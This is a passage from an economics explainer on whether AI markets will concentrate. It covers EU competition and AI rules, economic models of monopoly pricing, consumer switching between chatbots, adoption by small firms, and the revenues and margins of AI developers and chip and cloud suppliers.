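In his slides, Eeckhout also suggests separating a network from the companies that operate on it, though he does not apply this to AI there. For AI, it could require a model's developer to sell access to every software company on the same terms as to its own products. That would protect the smaller businesses that Autor expects will build on foundation models, but the developer could still charge all of them too much unless regulators also limited the price.

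### How far EU rules reach AI

The Digital Markets Act includes some of what Eeckhout asks for. It requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services that request it, and Google to share search data with other search engines on fair terms. The data rule matters for AI because Eeckhout considers data that a company can withhold one of the causes of market power. But the EU adopted the law in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and it covers a list of services such as search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. The list has no separate category for foundation models, so a chatbot falls under the law only if the Commission treats it as one of the listed services or a gatekeeper builds it into one.

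The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, covers the models themselves, but it regulates safety, transparency and copyright rather than prices or access for competitors. When the Clark Center asked whether the Act would put European technology firms at a disadvantage, Eeckhout predicted a "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide, much as American firms often follow California's. If that happens, the Act won't burden European firms more than others. Asked whether clear rules would encourage innovation, he said that uncertainty about policy is a huge risk for investors, and that delayed or haphazard regulation would be worse for the industry than the Act.

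Neither answer addresses the Act's effect on concentration. Garicano said in the same poll that the Act raises compliance costs. Costs that hardly vary with the number of customers are easier for a large company to bear. But he also noted that the Act puts more of the burden on the largest models, because it treats size as a measure of risk, and that it encourages open-source development, which could help others catch up. He still thought the overall effect on European firms was probably negative.

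The Commission has moved away from Eeckhout's position on mergers. Foo (2026), in *EU overhauls merger rules amid calls for European champions*, reported that the Commission proposed new rules in April to give companies more leeway to argue for the benefits of their deals. Some governments and telecoms companies wanted larger European firms that could compete with American and Asian ones, though Foo thought the draft unlikely to make such deals much easier. In the Clark Center's *European Mergers, European Growth?*, only 22% of the economists on its European panel agreed that the old rules had substantially held back productivity growth, while 43% disagreed, with votes weighted by confidence.

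Ordinary EU antitrust law also applies to AI companies, but regulators enforce it case by case, usually after the harm has begun. In March 2026 Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said regulators were examining how large technology firms might consolidate power across several layers of the AI industry, as the trade publication PYMNTS (2026) reported.

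## Do other economists' models and the evidence support this view?

Profits from AI could end up with three groups of companies. Some build models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others, such as Nvidia and Amazon, supply the chips and cloud computing that model builders need. The third and largest group is ordinary businesses that use AI, from banks to clothing chains. Eeckhout's forecast is mainly about the technology companies that develop and distribute AI, although he also gives the example of Inditex, which uses it. Evidence about one group may not apply to the others. For instance, developers could compete so hard that they make no profit, while the company that sells them chips earns large profits.

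Korinek and Vipra study the companies that build AI models. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) do too, in *Competition in Generative AI*, using records of what consumers pay. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) examine what happens to workers and customers when a single model builder can set its price, in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. Two other papers study the businesses that use AI. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models a whole economy, and *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) follows small online sellers. The main evidence on chip and cloud companies is their accounts.

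### How one developer could pull away

Korinek and Vipra come closest to Eeckhout's position. Besides economies of scale, they identify a risk that the market will "tip", meaning that one developer's lead starts to help it get further ahead. Suppose two developers each spend half their revenue on their next model, and one earns $12 billion while the other earns $8 billion. The first spends $6 billion and the second $4 billion. If the better model then brings the leader 70% of the same total revenue, the leader spends $7 billion on its next model and the other developer spends $3 billion. Investors can stop the gap from widening by financing the smaller developer, as they have done so far.

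Their other concern is vertical integration, where one company operates at several stages of production. A cloud company with its own model could charge rival developers more for computing, and a developer that also sells office software could keep its best model for its own product. This differs from Eeckhout's argument about scale, because the company can win customers in the second market without offering a lower price or a better product there. Anthropic faces this risk. Nearly half its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

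Korinek and Vipra are more cautious than Eeckhout about the outcome. They found competition fierce at the time of writing, and they treat a single winner as a danger to guard against rather than the likely result.

### How market power could hurt displaced workers twice

The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh worries that a few model providers could become "toll roads" across the economy (Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*). Athey and Scott Morton analyze the effects of such a toll. In their main model, a foreign monopolist sells AI to businesses in a small country. Those businesses stop using less skilled workers altogether, and the workers have to find jobs elsewhere, perhaps in care work. As more of them move into those jobs, each adds less to output, so their wages fall. This can happen even when AI is cheap.

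The second harm comes from raising the price of AI. In many models of automation, a more expensive machine helps the workers it replaced, because some firms go back to hiring them. Athey and Scott Morton assume instead that a firm either adopts AI or does not. A moderate price increase then brings back no jobs but still makes the firm's products more expensive for its customers, including the displaced workers.

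A call-center worker who earns $600 a week can buy six baskets of goods at $100 each. If AI pushes her into a job that pays $500 but lowers the price of a basket to $90, she can buy about 5.6. If the AI supplier then raises its fees and the price goes up to $98, she can buy only 5.1.

The monopolist can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee that every business pays to use it at all. Usage fees raise the cost of each product. Access fees keep some businesses from opening, which leaves customers with less choice. Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in a formula for the country's welfare with AI, relative to its welfare without it:

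welfare ratio = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + access fee))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (new income ÷ old income)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the industry using AI, F is a firm's fixed cost excluding the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 5, AI cuts unit costs by 20%, and the access fee is a quarter of F. The first term is 1.12 and the second is 0.97. If fees paid abroad and lower wages reduce national income by 8%, the third term is 0.92. The three terms then multiply to 1.00, so the country is no better off despite the lower unit costs.

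The supplier can raise its fees only until businesses would do better to go back to human workers, and the fall in those workers' wages lowers that limit. Within the limit, it can shift charges from one fee to another, so if a regulator caps only the usage fee, the supplier raises the access fee. A price cap under utility regulation would therefore have to cover both.

The model supports Eeckhout's view that market power in AI would be costly, but not his forecast, since it starts with a monopolist and does not explain how one would arise. It also differs on wages. In Eeckhout's research, high prices across many industries reduce output and therefore the demand for labor. In the model, workers first lose their jobs to AI, and high prices then add to the harm. The harm from high prices can shrink or disappear if the remaining industries need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions.

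Athey and Scott Morton also assume that the supplier's profits leave the country. That assumption fits Spain better than the United States, where many of the supplier's shareholders live.

### How loyal are paying consumers?

Egan and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on whether model builders could keep prices high. They used card payments by 174 million consumers between January 2021 and April 2026 to identify subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In April 2026, 2.9% of US consumers paid for at least one major AI service, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less.

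Chatbot providers kept 20% to 45% of their subscribers over a year, a lower share than for many other subscriptions, and switching increased around major model releases. Low retention alone does not prove that providers compete closely, since some people who left may have moved to a free version or given up on chatbots.

Egan and colleagues therefore estimated a model of demand. Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may value AI highly, or may find each service more useful alongside the other. The economists separated these explanations by following the same people over time. They found that consumers vary widely in how much they value AI but have only weak preferences between providers. Consumers are also very sensitive to price, and they increasingly treat the services as substitutes. Fewer now pay for several at once, because each service can do more of what the others do.

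These findings bear on prices more than on the number of firms. In the same data, 2.4% of consumers paid for an OpenAI product, about five in six of those who paid for any of the services. So this part of the market is already highly concentrated, but OpenAI would have trouble exploiting its position if customers can easily leave.

Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the models staying about equally good. Suppose two chatbots each cost $5 a month to supply. If they are equally good, competition pushes the price toward $5. If everyone values one of them at $10 a month more than the other, its owner can charge almost $15 and still win every customer, because the rival would have to sell below cost to keep any. Easy switching therefore stops an ordinary provider from charging a high price, but it also lets a clearly better provider take the whole market.

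Consumer subscriptions are also only part of the business. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that subscriptions brought in 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and about 20% of Anthropic's. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use of its models, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported. We can't tell from the card data whether companies switch models more or less easily than consumers do. A company that has built its software around one model may find it harder to leave, but it may find it easier if it can send each task to whichever model is cheapest.

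### Do large or small users gain more?

Firooz and colleagues, two of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, expect concentration among AI users to rise at first and then fall. In their model, a business must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, so large firms adopt it first. As AI improves, these firms become more productive and take a larger share of sales. Eventually AI becomes useful enough for smaller firms to adopt it too and win back some of those sales.

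Suppose one large firm sells $50 million of goods and ten small firms sell $5 million each, so the large firm has half the market. If AI raises the large firm's sales by 20% to $60 million, its share rises to about 55%. Once the small firms adopt AI and also grow by 20%, its share returns to 50%.

In the San Francisco model, concentration rises as AI spreads until about 15% of firms use it, then falls. A Census Bureau survey put the US figure at 18% in the winter of 2025–26, which suggests that further spread should now reduce concentration. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, so many firms that count as users have barely changed how they work. Because measures of AI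 use differ so much, the 15% threshold is not much of a guide to when concentration will start to fall.

In the model, the average markup can keep rising even after concentration starts to fall. This happens if firms adopt AI because it gets cheaper, since they keep part of what they save. If they adopt it because it gets easier to install, the average markup eventually falls as smaller firms with lower markups gain sales.

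Firooz and colleagues also looked at listed US companies, using job advertisements for workers with AI skills as a sign of adoption. From 2010 to 2018, in industries where the share of such advertisements grew one standard deviation faster, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. From 2019 to 2025, that difference was close to zero, but markups still rose about 4% more in those industries. These are correlations across fewer than 90 industries. The markup measure compares sales with cost of goods sold, so the dispute over overhead applies here too.

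The paper, which its authors label an incomplete draft, cannot test Eeckhout's forecast about developers because it assumes that there are many of them and that new ones enter until profits only cover the cost of entry. If a dominant developer kept AI expensive instead, small firms would adopt it later, and the stage in which large users gain an advantage would last longer.

Barwick and colleagues studied what happens when small firms get cheap access to AI tools. In 2024, a leading Chinese e-commerce platform added such tools to the software that sellers use to run their shops. The tools write listings, edit product images, suggest suppliers and help with customer service. They are free for a month and then cost 99 yuan (about $14) a month. The economists compared sellers that adopted the tools with similar sellers that did not, before and after adoption. They limited the main analysis to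 firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000).

Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through more orders. In product categories where buyers and sellers had been poorly informed, more new firms entered and existing ones sold more, so adopters were not just taking sales from others. Blanchard asked why the largest players should gain proportionally more from AI. On this platform, the smallest sellers gained more, relative to their size, than somewhat larger ones.

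But even the larger sellers in this analysis are small businesses, so the result doesn't show that a corner shop would gain on Inditex. Sellers also chose whether to adopt the AI, and those that did may have been more ambitious, although a second statistical method meant to correct for this gave similar results. The platform, the one large company involved, developed the AI, holds data on every seller and sets the fee. If a $14 tool raises a shop's sales by half, the platform could charge much more for it. That would be the kind of access fee that Athey and Scott Morton analyze, and the small firms' gains could go to the platform.

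### Who is making money?

So far, the model builders have grown very quickly without earning much. The table gives revenue and adjusted operating margins for the two largest independent developers. The margin is profit from running the business as a share of revenue, after each company leaves out certain costs. The OpenAI figures come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. The Anthropic figures come from its stock-market filings, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

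| Company | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Adjusted margin, Q2 | Adjusted margin, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | −150% | −109% |
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17 billion | 19% | 15% |

OpenAI therefore lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic nearly broke even. Without the adjustments, it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice. That loss also includes about $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. The revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

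The suppliers were already making big profits before these sums grew so large. Nvidia had an operating profit of about $81 billion on sales of $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, a margin of 62%. Amazon's cloud division made almost $40 billion on sales of $108 billion in 2024, or 37%, though it also sells many services other than AI computing.

Since then, developers have promised to buy far more. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. An earlier version of the filing listed $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them. As long as Anthropic stays solvent, it must pay the suppliers on the contracts it cannot cancel, whether or not customers want the computing.

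High supplier profits do not prove lasting market power. Carollo and colleagues report that prices of memory chips and other data center inputs have risen, which a temporary shortage would also cause. Nvidia has competitors too, since Anthropic also uses computing systems from Google, Amazon and AMD, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so they can profit from its success even if it takes customers from their own models.

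Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out computing power, so strong competition among AI developers could increase these companies' profits instead of ending their dominance. This possibility complicates Eeckhout's forecast that the five big technology companies will compete until few remain.

### Two ways to read the losses

Competition may explain the developers' losses. They spend heavily to match each other's models and cut prices to win customers, so most of the benefit goes to users. Anthropic estimates that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. OpenAI's recent growth followed "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If this continues, investors may never earn back what they have put in.

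The other explanation is that developers are racing to be the sole survivor. Suppose five equally matched developers each lose $30 billion and only one remains. Each has a one in five chance of winning, so the investment makes sense only if the survivor is expected to earn at least $150 billion in later profits. Investors who believed Eeckhout's forecast might accept losses like OpenAI's in the hope of such profits.

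Prices are low during both a race and lasting competition, so we can't yet tell from the companies' accounts which is happening. Once some developers had given up, the winner of a race could raise prices, while firms in lasting competition would still have to keep them near cost. Anthropic's results fit the race explanation less well than OpenAI's, because Anthropic is near break-even and doesn't need a future monopoly to justify its current prices. However, its long-term commitments only make sense if its revenue keeps growing.

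### Training costs, open models and switching

The number of developers that can survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI models and half of it is left after running costs. If each developer needs $20 billion a year to keep its model competitive, the market can support five. If that cost rises to $50 billion and the market stays the same size, it can support only two. If the original cost and the market both double, there is still room for five. Strong competition can also lead to concentration by pushing prices down. If price cuts leave only a quarter of the original $200 billion after running costs, the market can support just two developers, even if each still needs only $20 billion.

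Eeckhout's argument requires the fixed cost to stay large relative to the market. Anthropic's results suggest the opposite for part of 2026. Its revenue rose from about two thirds of its computing costs at the end of 2025 to about twice those costs by the second quarter of 2026, but the cost of computing jumped again in the third quarter.

Open models could keep prices down even if only one leading developer survived. A customer who can run a free model that is almost as good will pay extra only for the difference. For routine work such as sorting emails, last year's model may be good enough, while a drug company might pay a great deal for a small improvement. Athey and Scott Morton mention open models and fast followers as possible checks on market power, and cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that it is hard to stop others from catching up. But somebody has to pay to train the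 free models, and fewer companies will be willing to if training costs keep rising.

There is good evidence on whether consumers switch between AI suppliers, but little on whether businesses do. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers spending more than $100,000 a year when it filed its prospectus, up from 950 in September 2025, and OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter. Businesses are clearly willing to try new suppliers, but many of these customers were probably buying AI on this scale for the first time rather than leaving a competitor, so it is unclear how easily they would switch later.
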